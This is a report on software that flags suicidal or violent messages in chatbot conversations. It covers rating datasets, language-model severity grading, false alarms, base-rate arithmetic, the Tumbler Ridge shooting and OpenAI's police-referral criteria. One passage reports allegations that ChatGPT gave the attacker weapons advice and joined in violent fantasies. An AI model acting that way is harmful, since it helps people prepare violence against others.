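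Some datasets skip raters and label every post from a suicide forum as suicidal, which mislabels some posts. All 516 posts in Krishnan and colleagues' collection come from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis, and their psychiatrist found no clear sign of personal risk in 127 of them. Many people go there to comfort others or to ask how to help a friend.

| Source | Text | What the label records |
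|---|---|---|
| CLPsych 2019 | Reddit users' posts | A clinician's or crowdworker's opinion of the user |
| Chhetri and colleagues | Bluesky posts | A language model's answer, with human checks on a sample |
| Krishnan and colleagues | Reddit posts | One psychiatrist's opinion of the post |
| McCoy and colleagues | Hospital discharge notes | Death by suicide |
| Bittar and colleagues | Mental health notes | Hospital admission for a suicide attempt |
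| Dimambro and colleagues | Veterans' clinical notes | Death by suicide |

The studies that record what happened to people use text written by clinicians, while those that use people's own writing rely on someone else's impression for the label. Cook, Progovac and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Use of Natural Language Processing (NLP) to Predict Suicidal Ideation*, came closer to combining people's own words with a record of what happened to them. They asked people who had recently left psychiatric care in Madrid "how do you feel today?" and used the replies to predict suicidal thoughts. But the outcome was still what those people reported on a questionnaire, not whether they attempted suicide.

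A high score on a forum dataset therefore means that the software agrees with the dataset's raters. The score doesn't show how many of the people who wrote the posts later harmed themselves, or whether the people the software didn't flag were safe.

### Giving a language model a psychiatrist's definitions

A large language model can grade a post without any training examples, if someone writes out what each grade means. *Beyond the Flag* compares this method with an ordinary moderation service, the kind of tool that platforms use to catch content that breaks their rules. The psychiatrist Jungjin Kim defined four levels of severity, based on the Columbia scale, and sorted the 516 posts into them:

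- **Indicator (127 posts).** The post mentions suicide but shows no clear personal risk, as when someone worries about a friend. A clinician would only make sure that help was easy to find.
- **Ideation (54 posts).** The author is hopeless, feels like a burden or wishes not to exist, but has no plan. A clinician would talk with the person, make a safety plan and follow up.
- **Behavior (123 posts).** The author is actively suicidal and shows signs such as considering a method or seeking help as a last resort. A clinician would want to see the person promptly.
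- **Attempt (212 posts).** The author describes a past or imminent attempt, or is saying goodbye. Clinicians treat this as an emergency.

Each level calls for a different response, so a system that can only classify people as "risky" or "not risky" will either overreact to some people or do too little for others. A California law has required operators of companion chatbots to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" since January 2026.

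OpenAI's moderation service gives each post scores for self-harm content, which the researchers converted into levels using thresholds they set by eye. The service separated the two lower levels from the two upper ones with an F1 of 0.860, but calling every post severe would have scored 0.79, because nearly two-thirds of the posts belonged in the upper levels.

The service did much worse at telling all four levels apart. Its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores on the four levels, was 0.395, while random guessing would have scored about 0.24. Most of its mistakes overstated the risk. It put 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts in the Attempt level, which gave many people who had written about wishing not to exist the same grade as people saying goodbye.

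Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model from Anthropic, scored 0.562 on grading severity when given Kim's definitions, 42% higher than the moderation service. It did slightly worse than the service on the simpler split, scoring 0.836. Every other language model given the definitions also graded severity better than the service. More expensive models did not do better than Haiku. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.520 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.505. Asking Haiku to reason before answering lowered its score to 0.435.

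The researchers acknowledge that their experiment can't show that the definitions explain the result, even though they credit the definitions in the abstract. The moderation service and the language models differ in much more than their instructions, and the experiment left out the obvious comparison, giving the same language models a vague prompt with no definitions. The researchers mention a companion study that makes this comparison on different texts, but they do not rely on it in *Beyond the Flag*. Changing the wording of the definitions made little difference.

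Kim also wrote the definitions and the prompt, and labelled all the posts. He finished the definitions and the prompt before labelling, so he couldn't adjust them to fit his labels. Even so, a model that follows Kim's instructions has an advantage in a test of agreement with Kim. Two other psychiatrists rated 20 of the posts using his definitions and never differed from him, or from each other, by more than one level. This suggests that other clinicians can apply the definitions, but 20 posts are too few to show how reliable the other 496 labels are.

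The collection also contains only posts from a crisis forum, so the results can't show how often the service would flag ordinary messages about a recipe, a break-up or a bad day at work. Nearly everything people type into a general chatbot is ordinary, so the service's precision in real use depends on how often it flags such messages.

In a second test, the researchers used 405 single sentences written by a clinician, 180 of which were happy, neutral, sad or angry and unrelated to suicide. On these 405 sentences, the moderation service's F1 for separating severe from less severe fell to between 0.40 and 0.43. Krishnan and colleagues attribute the drop to false alarms on the less severe sentences. But a service that flagged every sentence would have scored 0.50, so this one must also have missed some of the severe ones. The language models did far better on these sentences, and here reasoning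 before answering helped Haiku, perhaps because a model is less likely to stray from the definitions when the text is short.

### Harmless messages that sound like warnings

The false alarms in these studies fall into recognisable types. The messages below are invented.

| Type | Example | What the software gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbole | "If this printer jams again I'm going to lose it." | It takes an exaggeration literally. |
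| Humour | "Day three of the office diet. Tell my family I loved them." | It misses the joke. |
| Quotation | "'I want to vanish' is the best line in the film." | It attributes someone else's words to the writer. |
| Concern for someone else | "My brother says he wants to die. What do I say to him?" | It puts the wrong person in danger. |
| Fiction | "In chapter nine, Mara writes her goodbye letter." | It confuses a character with the author. |
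| Advocacy | "Depression is an illness. Check on your friends today." | It mistakes a topic for a confession. |
| Religious or cultural language | "I'm ready to go home whenever the Lord calls me." | It reads a statement of faith as a wish to die. |

Some of these messages still deserve a response. The writer with the suicidal brother may badly need a helpline number, even though it would be a mistake to record that writer as suicidal. Anthropic's classifier flags such messages on purpose.

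The Bluesky study best shows how common these errors can be. The human readers found no disclosure of distress in 207 posts, but Llama marked 110 of them as disclosures. Many of the 110 were awareness campaigns, comments on public figures, messages of support for other people, or everyday uses of words like "depressing" and "panic". Llama was given each post without the surrounding conversation, which makes a joke or a quotation harder to spot. A larger model given the whole conversation might do better.

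Suicide-related posts produced far fewer false alarms. Llama wrongly marked only 2 of 211 posts as suicidal, even though the collection was full of news, jokes and fiction about suicide. It had trouble recognising distress in general, which is much vaguer.

An app built specifically for emotional support tended to treat exaggeration as an emergency. Yenikent, Vinijtrongjit and Ng (2026), in *Copewell*, describe the app, which their company makes and which monitors conversations for signs of a crisis. They tested it on 50 scenarios, 30 of them about crisis detection, including some in which a user exaggerated out of frustration. The app scored 68% on those, its lowest result. Yet they also report a precision of 100% in the same test, which would mean that every escalation was appropriate. The two results are hard to reconcile, and no outside group has repeated the test. The low score is probably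 more believable, since developers have little reason to invent a weakness in their own product.

Religious and cultural language can lead a model to misread a person's state of mind. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations with distressed users, only some of whom had delusional beliefs. One simulated user without delusions was a 50-year-old Latina woman whose mother was in hospital. She wanted to try burning sage and using lavender oil instead of the hospital's medicines, and she felt the doctors had given up on her mother's spirit. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, labelled this a "spiritual-messianic" delusion and began to question her belief. Her plan to replace the medicines might reasonably worry a nurse, but it was part of a family argument about treatment, and nothing in it suggested psychosis.

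The model wrongly found delusions in 62% of the messages from distressed users who had none. Another small model, OLMo-3-7B, made that mistake only 1% of the time but missed 80% of the messages that did contain delusions. Two larger models were better balanced, with false positive rates of 3% and 11% and miss rates of 21% and 16%. Since the users were simulated, these figures cannot show how often real people's faith or customs would cause the same error, or which groups it would harm most.

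### Real disclosures that don't sound like warnings

Software also misses people who express a wish to die without using the expected words. In the Bluesky sample, human readers found 65 posts in which the author disclosed suicidal thoughts, and Llama missed 29 of them. Many of the missed posts were short or hinted at a wish to die without stating it. Others made sense only with context the model could not see. "I won't be a problem for much longer" contains no word about death, and it could come from a suicidal teenager or an employee who has just resigned.

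The true share of missed disclosures is probably higher, because Chhetri and colleagues collected only posts that contained words from their lists. The study left out anyone who used none of those words.

Newer methods also do poorly on vague disclosures. In *Beyond the Flag*, every method did worst on Ideation, the level that covers hopelessness and passive wishes to be dead, and none scored above 0.324 on it. There were only 54 such posts, so the exact figure is uncertain, but Krishnan and colleagues doubt that text alone can always separate passive suicidal thoughts from ordinary distress. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) tested five chatbots on more than 2,000 messages covering suicidal thoughts, self-harm and other crises. The chatbots were generally reliable when users stated a crisis openly, but all five handled indirect or ambiguous signs poorly.

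Software could look for distress in general to catch people who never mention death, but the Bluesky figures suggest that this would raise many more false alarms. Llama missed 29 of 65 disclosures and raised 2 false alarms when it looked for suicidal thoughts. When it looked for any mental distress, it missed only 1 of 43 but raised 110 false alarms. The two samples contained different posts, so it is unknown how many of the 29 missed authors the broader search would have found.

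## Does distress predict an intention to harm other people?

Companies also search messages for malicious intent. Distress is somewhat correlated with violence against others. Many mass attackers were suicidal, and people who harm themselves commit violent crimes at a higher rate than people who don't. But this doesn't mean that a distressed person is likely to attack anyone.

### Attackers who were suicidal

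*A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) used police files to examine 63 people who opened fire in public places in the United States between 2000 and 2013. Thirty (48%) had thought about suicide or attempted it before the attack. Five showed no sign of either, and the files on the other 28 held too little evidence to tell, so the true share could be anywhere from 48% to 92%.

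In a 2015 national survey that Silver and colleagues cite for comparison, 4% of American adults had seriously considered suicide in the past year. The 48% figure for the shooters covers their whole lives, but 21 of the 63, or a third, had shown suicidal signs in the year before they attacked. That is about eight times the survey figure. The sample may exaggerate the difference, because these 63 shooters were more likely to have died by suicide at the end of the attack than the 97 whom the FBI left out.

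Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021), in *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, studied 170 people who carried out shootings that killed at least four victims between 1966 and 2019. Of the 168 whose suicidality they recorded, 53 (32%) had been suicidal beforehand and another 68 intended to die in the attack. The two groups together make up 72%, but a plan to die in the attack may come to light only afterwards.

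Fewer still had voiced suicidal thoughts. *Seasonality of Mass Shooting Events and Deaths by Suicide* cites figures showing that about 15% of American mass shooters who attempted suicide during the attack had previously expressed suicidal thoughts, compared with 3% of those who made no attempt. These lower figures may be more relevant to software that reads messages.

Mental health symptoms in general are a much weaker sign that someone intends to harm others than suicidality is. The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) covers 180 people who carried out 173 attacks between 2016 and 2020, each of which killed or injured at least three people. Of the attackers, 58% had experienced symptoms such as depression, psychosis or suicidal thoughts. The Secret Service also cites an estimate that over half of Americans will receive a psychiatric diagnosis in their lifetime. The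 two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the researchers relied on public information and probably missed some attackers' symptoms. Even so, a history of mental health problems does little to distinguish attackers from the general population.

### Self-harm and violent crime

Mass attacks are a tiny share of all violence. For ordinary violent crime, the best evidence comes from Sweden, where national registers let researchers follow a whole population. *Association between deliberate self-harm and violent criminality* (Sahlin, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues, 2017) followed about 1.85 million people born between 1982 and 1998, from age 15 for an average of eight years. About 55,000 (3%) received clinical care for self-harm.

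The patients who self-harmed had 4.9 times the rate of violent crime convictions of everyone else. After the researchers adjusted for psychiatric conditions and socioeconomic status, the ratio fell to 1.8. Much of the raw association therefore reflects other problems that are more common among people who self-harm. A system with data only on self-harm could use the full 4.9-fold difference to predict convictions, but it would partly be flagging people for being ill or poor.

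Karolinska Institutet's *Self-harm linked to violence towards others* (2017), a summary from the researchers' university, gives the numbers needed to treat self-harm as a test for violence:

| | Violent crime conviction | No such conviction | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Care for self-harm | 8,155 | 47,030 | 55,185 |
| No care for self-harm | 58,406 | 1,736,934 | 1,795,340 |
| Total | 66,561 | 1,783,964 | 1,850,525 |

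About 15% of the people who had received care for self-harm also had a violent conviction, compared with 3% of the others. As a warning sign, self-harm would therefore have been wrong about 85% of the people it flagged and would have missed 88% of those with a conviction. These figures overstate its accuracy, because the table includes people whose conviction came before their self-harm.

The researchers found a similar association when they started with people convicted of violent crimes and looked for self-harm. They concluded that both behaviours probably come from a shared vulnerability, and found no support for the idea that self-harm causes violence. *The Co-occurrence of Self-Harm and Aggression*, a review, lists some likely shared causes, including childhood adversity, impulsivity and difficulty managing emotions. In most of the studies it describes, more than 20% of people who had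 harmed themselves had also been aggressive, and in one study 74% had. Aggression is much broader than violent crime, though, and some samples came from prisons and clinics.

Sahlin and colleagues recommend that clinicians ask people who self-harm about aggression, and ask aggressive patients about self-harm. A clinician can ask both questions in one appointment and offer help with either problem. The findings give much less reason to suspect someone who has only written a sad message, which is a far weaker sign than self-harm serious enough to need treatment.

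### Why suicidal people are rarely future attackers

Research on mass attackers starts with the violence and looks back for suicidal thoughts. A chatbot company starts with a suicidal user and has to look forward. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 70% of mass attackers and 5% of the public have suicidal thoughts, and that 1 person in 5 million will carry out an attack in the coming year. Suicidal thoughts are then 14 times as common among attackers:

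0.70 ÷ 0.05 = 14

Multiplying the original chance by 14 gives the chance that a person with suicidal thoughts will attack:

14 × (1 ÷ 5,000,000) = 1 ÷ 357,000, approximately

A country of 50 million people would have 10 future attackers, seven of them among the 2.5 million people with suicidal thoughts. Anyone who treated all 2.5 million as dangerous would be right about only those seven, or about 1 in 357,000. Even if all 10 attackers had suicidal thoughts, only 1 in 250,000 people with such thoughts would be a future attacker.

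A useful sign must be very rare among people who will never attack anyone. Suppose that half of future attackers had written down a plan to attack a particular place, and that only 1 in 100,000 other people had. Such plans would be 50,000 times as common among future attackers, and someone with one would have about a 1 in 100 chance of attacking. These figures are also invented, but they show why a sign found in fewer attackers can be far more informative.

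### Reading hostility from faces and tone

Anyone who relied on anger rather than sadness as a sign of violence would have missed two-thirds of the 63 shooters whom Silver and colleagues studied, because people had noticed worrying anger in only 21 of them.

The US Transportation Security Administration trained officers to watch airport passengers for signs of stress, fear and deception, and to pick out those who might be dangerous for extra screening. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the agency had spent about $900 million on this since 2007 without showing that it worked. The auditors cited reviews of more than 400 studies, which found that people detect deception from behaviour no better than chance, or only slightly better. A government trial had found that the trained officers did better than random selection, but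 the auditors considered its design too weak for the result to be conclusive.

The agency later revised its list of signs. In 2017 the auditors examined the evidence for the 36 signs on the new list and found no valid support for 28.

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether faces reveal emotions. People scowl more often than chance would predict when they are angry, but they are often angry without scowling, and they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating. An observer who infers hostile intent from a scowl has to guess both that the person is angry and that the anger will lead to violence, and either guess may be wrong.

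People can state their plans in a written message, which they can't do with a facial expression. The airport programme's record is therefore better evidence against judging intent from an angry or despairing tone than against acting on an explicit plan. People can also feign emotion to influence how a model responds.

### What threat assessors look for

Threat assessment means judging whether a particular person is moving toward an attack and finding ways to prevent it. Teams typically combine police and mental health expertise. They gather information from people who know the person and look for signs that the person has a target, is planning or preparing an attack, or has told a third party about an intention to do harm, which is called leakage.

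Silver and colleagues found these signs, along with more emotional ones, in many of the 63 shooters:

| What the files showed | Share of shooters |
|---|---:|
| A grievance, real or imagined | 79% |
| At least one victim chosen in advance | 64% |
| Mental health problems that worried others | 62% |
| Leakage of violent intent | 56% |
| A gun bought legally for the attack | 40% |
| Anger that worried others | 33% |

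Every case showed some evidence of planning, partly because the FBI had excluded spontaneous shootings. Where the researchers could work out how long the planning took, 77% of the shooters had spent at least a week on it.

Mental health problems were about as common among these shooters as leakage, but they are also widespread among other people. Tens of millions of Americans have them, while hardly anyone buys a gun to carry out a massacre. Silver and colleagues did not measure how common leakage or planning is among people who never attack, though, and they warn readers not to treat any of the behaviours as predictive. The case for looking at planning rather than emotion therefore rests partly on common sense, but it is still strong because planning, unlike sadness, is part of carrying out most attacks.

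If the grieving user did write that he could kill his mother's doctor, a threat assessor would want to know whether he had gone looking for the doctor, obtained a weapon or told anyone else he meant to do it. Whom he blames may also matter. *A Systematic Review Comparing the Pre-event Behaviours of Suicide by Mass Violence* describes a theory that people who blame themselves for their troubles are more likely to turn to suicide, while those who blame others are more likely to attack them. But people often blame a doctor after a death, so his anger alone would be weak evidence that he intends to harm the doctor.

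An explicit threat would not be conclusive either. According to Silver and colleagues, research has found no correlation between direct threats and later attacks, and most of the shooters had not threatened a target. The Secret Service warns against waiting for a specific threat. Few of the attackers who had threatened their eventual targets had specified a time or place.

Distress still matters once somebody has spoken of violence. In the study by Peterson and colleagues, 66% of the shooters who had been suicidal before the attack had leaked their intentions, compared with 32% of those who showed no sign of it. The researchers concluded that leakage was more often a cry for help than a bid for fame. They argue that suspending such a person from school or bringing criminal charges may make the crisis worse. The estimates are imprecise, and because everyone in the study went on to kill, it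 can't show how often help would have worked. But it gives a reason to respond with care as well as suspicion when suicidal people talk about killing others.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. Mother Jones (2026) reported that the activity was extensive and that employees debated whether to tell the police. Company leaders decided the activity did not meet their threshold of "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

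The user was Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five children and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack, as the force confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

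The systems that flagged the account scanned for misuse, including possible help with violence. Nothing in the published reports suggests that sadness triggered the flag. Van Rootselaar had a history of suicidal ideation and had been hospitalized involuntarily, but mental health services and the police had known about her troubles for years. The case is therefore poor evidence that distress indicates malicious intent. The dispute is over what OpenAI should have done about the violent content it had already found.

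Two weeks after the attack, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that reviewers in June 2025 had not found "credible and imminent planning". The company had since made its criteria more flexible, so reviewers could refer a user to the police even if the conversation did not reveal the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account.

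O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", so OpenAI may have relaxed its rule before the shooting. If so, the change did not help, because the company had already closed the case. She did not mention any review of older cases under the new criteria. In her letter, O'Leary also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after Van Rootselaar's name became public. The company promised to get better at detecting banned users who return and to give the Canadian police a direct contact.

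In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The current rule, which OpenAI published a few days later, keeps the old standard of imminent and credible risk, but the more flexible criteria change what evidence can meet it. Reviewers assess serious cases against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.

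In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Separating those cases from threats to others makes sense because suicidal people rarely attack anyone, but reviewers still face hard decisions about users who write about both. Mother Jones describes one such user, the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. He had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, but he had also asked what happens to school shooters in court and when the student union was busiest. Those questions were much stronger reasons for concern than his suicidal thoughts.

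### Arguments over calling the police

Supporters of a lower threshold can cite the Secret Service's finding that attackers rarely announce a time and place. A rule that requires those details will miss most attackers. Chatbot conversations are also private, so classmates and relatives can't notice and report a worrying one, and the company may be the only one that knows about it.

A report might also have connected separate warnings. Police had been to Van Rootselaar's home in 2023 after she started a fire, and at one point had taken guns from the house, which they later returned. OpenAI presumably knew little of this, and the police did not know about the chats. An investigator who knew about both might have seen a danger that neither the company nor the police recognised alone. Banning the account did not combine this information. One Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that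 the ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk.

The main argument against a lower threshold is the number of harmless people it would affect. ChatGPT had more than 800 million users when Mother Jones published its account in April 2026. Reporting 1 in 100,000 of them to the police would produce more than 8,000 reports, and many of those could concern novelists, gamers or people venting their anger. The Secret Service's evidence comes only from attackers, so it shows how many attackers a strict rule would miss but not how many harmless users a looser one would report.

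Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces "lots of false alarms" and that police have often responded badly to genuine warnings. OpenAI has also cited the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. It is far from certain that a call to the police would have saved anyone in Tumbler Ridge, where they already had several reasons for concern.

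British Columbia's government takes the opposite view. It sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, and *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* (Owen, 2026) quotes the government's assertion that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". It is reasonable to say that a call could have prevented the attack, but whether it would have depends on what officers would have found and what the law would have let them do. Days later, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that the province had also asked the federal government to change the criminal law to make AI companies accountable.

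Lawsuits filed in April on behalf of victims allege that GPT-4o played a crucial role in the attack, according to Michigan Public (2026). In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described new allegations that ChatGPT had given Van Rootselaar weapons advice and joined in graphic violent fantasies in the months before the shooting. If these allegations are right, OpenAI's failure went well beyond not making a phone call, because its own product took part in the conversations that should have worried the company.

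The best argument for the new rule is that it no longer requires details that attackers seldom give. A threat assessment team between the company and the police could reduce false alarms by finding out more about a user before officers visit. Nothing in the case supports lowering the threshold for users who are merely sad or angry.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its looser criteria for referring users to the police have prevented any attacks, or how many harmless people they have exposed to investigation. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for January to June 2026, including 28 emergency requests from governments for user data and 126,597 reports about child safety, but not the number of users OpenAI referred to the police over possible violence. Outsiders would need that number and some record of what the police found to judge the criteria's effects.

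## How many people are flagged by mistake, and who are they?

OpenAI's October 2025 post on sensitive conversations estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 1 in 2,000, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. According to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the 0.15% of weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent amount to more than a million people. OpenAI's post gives no false positive rate, but readers can use the 0.05% figure to work out how many flags would be wrong at a given level of accuracy.

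### One million messages

The earlier formula for positive predictive value is a form of Bayes' theorem. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. At a base rate of 0.05%, the chance that a flagged message really contains such signs is:

(0.9 × 0.0005) ÷ [(0.9 × 0.0005) + (0.01 × 0.9995)] = 0.043

Of a million messages, 500 contain signs of suicidal ideation or intent. The detector correctly flags 450 of these and wrongly flags 9,995 of the other 999,500, so only 4.3% of its 10,445 flags are right.

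Better sensitivity would hardly help. Only 4.8% of the detector's flags would be right even if it caught all 500. For half of the flags to be right, false flags would have to fall from 9,995 to 450, which requires a specificity of about 99.955%. The detector could then make only one mistake in about 2,200 harmless messages, including all the jokes, song lyrics and exaggerations that software tends to misread.

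The same detector does much better where signs of danger are more common:

| Share of messages with signs | Correct flags per million | False flags per million | Flags that are right |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 450 | 9,995 | 4.3% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

The top row isn't far-fetched, since 0.01% is OpenAI's estimate for messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

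OpenAI's own detector is probably more specific than 99%. The imaginary detector, with 99% specificity, flags just over 1% of all messages, about 20 times the 0.05% that OpenAI estimates contain signs of suicidal ideation or intent. OpenAI must have used a more precise detector to get that figure, or corrected for false alarms. The company warns that its estimates may change materially, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when the signs are so rare. NPR was still relying on the estimates in September 2026.

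The share flagged by mistake can be higher when we count people instead of messages. Suppose that about 33,000 people send the million messages, roughly 30 each, and that 50 of them (0.15%) write all 500 of the messages with signs. With a specificity of 99.955%, about half of the messages a detector flags are correctly flagged. But the 450 correct flags belong to at most 50 people, while the 450 false ones could fall on nearly 450 different people. In that case, only about a tenth of the people flagged would have written anything suicidal. This estimate is rough because OpenAI's figure for users covers only explicit signs, and because repeated false flags on the same people would lower the number wrongly flagged.

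In all these calculations, a flag is correct if the message contains signs of suicidal ideation or intent. Most people who write such messages will not attempt suicide, so the share of flags that precede an attempt would be even smaller.

### Why test results look so much better

Researchers usually test detectors on collections in which dangerous messages are common, because a realistic sample would contain too few to study. In *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions*, Zhong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe CoPoLLM, a counselling system that decides when to switch from ordinary counselling to crisis intervention. They tested it on 938 samples that experts had labelled high-risk and on a control group of normal samples. It switched to crisis intervention for 80.70% of the high-risk samples and 3.05% of the normal ones, and 96.36% of the samples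 for which it switched were high-risk.

Those three figures are consistent only if the control group was about as large as the high-risk group, so about half of the test samples were high-risk. The component would then have made about 757 correct switches and 29 false ones. On ChatGPT, 1 in 2,000 messages is high-risk. At that base rate, the same sensitivity and false positive rate would produce about 404 correct flags and 30,485 false ones per million messages, a precision of 1.3%.

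The 1.3% is an illustration, and CoPoLLM's real-world precision is unknown. Its false positive rate might be lower on a general chatbot, where most messages are about homework or recipes and are nothing like a counselling session. But a balanced test can't support Zhong and colleagues' claim that their high precision "effectively mitigates the risk of alert fatigue for human supervisors", who could face about 75 false alarms for every real one on a general chatbot.

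The test may also have been too easy. Zhong and colleagues define the component's input to include the risk level that experts assigned to each sample. If they kept that risk level in the input during the test, the input already contained the answer. The full CoPoLLM language models had to predict the risk level without the experts' label, and they missed between 20% and 41% of high-risk samples, depending on the base model.

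### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, using 20,000 randomly chosen real conversations from September and December 2025. All the users had agreed to share their data for research. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

Ash pairs a chatbot trained to offer crisis resources with a separate classifier that can display a crisis banner. To find what the classifier had missed, the researchers used a language model (the "judge") to check every conversation four times for suicidal ideation or non-suicidal self-injury. Psychologists then reviewed the conversations that only the judge had flagged.

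They confirmed 80 conversations that the classifier had missed. In 77 of these, the chatbot had offered crisis resources anyway. In the other three, which involved self-harm, it had not, although one user later wrote that talking to Ash had made the urge go away. The chatbot also recognised some disclosures that the classifier could not. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts and levels of risk, and when the user later wrote only in the code, the chatbot responded to it with crisis resources.

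The audit's reviewers also received too many false alarms at first. In September, one flag in four readings was enough to send a conversation to the psychologists. They reviewed 276 and confirmed 45, or 16%. This was more work than they could sustain, so in December the researchers required flags in at least three of the four readings. The psychologists then reviewed 68 conversations and confirmed 35, or 51%. The stricter rule probably did little harm, because among the September conversations flagged only once or twice, the psychologists had found nobody who disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm without receiving crisis resources.

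To estimate the judge's accuracy, clinicians read another 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing what the software had decided. Six of them (1.0%) contained suicidal ideation or self-harm. Under the stricter rule, the judge flagged all six and five others, so 6 of its 11 flags were right. With so few cases, its true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 83%, and its sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

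The judge's specificity was 99.2%, barely better than the imaginary detector's. More than half of its flags were right, mainly because the base rate was as high as 1.0%, which is unsurprising on an app that people open to talk about their mental health. With the same accuracy and OpenAI's base rate of 0.05%, under 6% of its flags would be right. This comparison is loose because the 1.0% counts whole conversations and the 0.05% counts single messages.

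These results are for the judge, which Ash's users never encounter. Stamatis and colleagues do not report how often the banner appeared by mistake, and the psychologists did not review the 456 conversations that the judge and the classifier had both flagged. The random sample suggests that about 200 of the 20,000 conversations contained suicidal ideation or self-harm. If so, many of the 456 were false alarms, but the estimate of 200 is based on six cases and could easily be off by a factor of two.

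### How sure should a system be before it acts?

As OpenAI puts it, "we have to tolerate some false positives". How many depends on what happens after a flag. Acting makes sense when the probability of danger times the benefit of acting exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance that the person is in danger, B is how much good the response does if they are, and C is how much harm it does if they are not. Rearranging this gives the threshold:

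p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose a helpline banner does 10 units of good for someone in danger and causes anyone else 0.1 units of annoyance. It is worth showing whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. Suppose a police visit does 100 units of good for someone in danger and 150 units of harm to someone who is not. It is worth making only when the chance is above 60%. These values are invented, but with any plausible ones, a single threshold can't suit both responses. A 4.3% chance that a message is a real warning would justify the banner but is far below the threshold for the visit.

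A detector's precision is an average over everything it flags. If 4.3% of its flags are right, the chance of danger is higher than 4.3% for the most alarming messages and lower for those that barely crossed the threshold. An engineer deciding whether to lower the threshold should look at the messages just below it, because those are the ones the change would add.

CoPoLLM uses points to train the component that makes this choice. The component gains 4 points for switching to crisis intervention when the risk is high, loses 1 point for failing to switch when the risk is high, and loses 2 points for switching when there is no risk. On those values alone, switching has the higher expected score when the chance of high risk is above 2 in 7, or about 29%. The penalty for a needless switch is twice the penalty for a missed crisis, which is odd for a safety system, although the large reward for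 a correct switch makes up for it.

Researchers can reach different thresholds from the same data, depending on how they weigh missed cases against false alarms. *Considerations for evaluating the practical utility of machine learning* examined this in suicide risk models. For the more precise models in groups where suicide was rare, giving sensitivity ten times the weight of precision generally lowered the best threshold from the 99.9th percentile of scores to the 99th, which means flagging 1 patient in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000.

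Companies can also add a second check before they do anything drastic. OpenAI, for example, has people review a flag before it alerts a trusted contact, and aims to finish that review within an hour. If reviewers received the 10,445 flags from the million messages, kept 90% of the correct ones and dismissed 95% of the false ones, they would pass on 405 real cases and about 500 mistakes. This would make 45% of the alerts right instead of 4.3%. But strangers would read thousands of private messages, and the reviewers would miss another 45 real cases.

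OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* describes alerts to parents of teenagers when reviewers find signs of acute distress. The company admits that it may sometimes raise an alarm when there is no real danger, but considers it "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent. That is a reasonable choice if most parents respond well, but it in effect assumes that C is small, which will not be true in every family.

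### Race and missed suicides

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. For example, Yates Coley and colleagues built two models to predict suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit, using records of nearly 14 million visits to seven American health systems. Both models looked accurate across the whole sample. However, Kaiser Permanente's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) reports that the 5% of visits one model scored as riskiest included nearly half of the visits followed by suicide among White patients, but only about 7% of those among Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients, which is barely better than chance.

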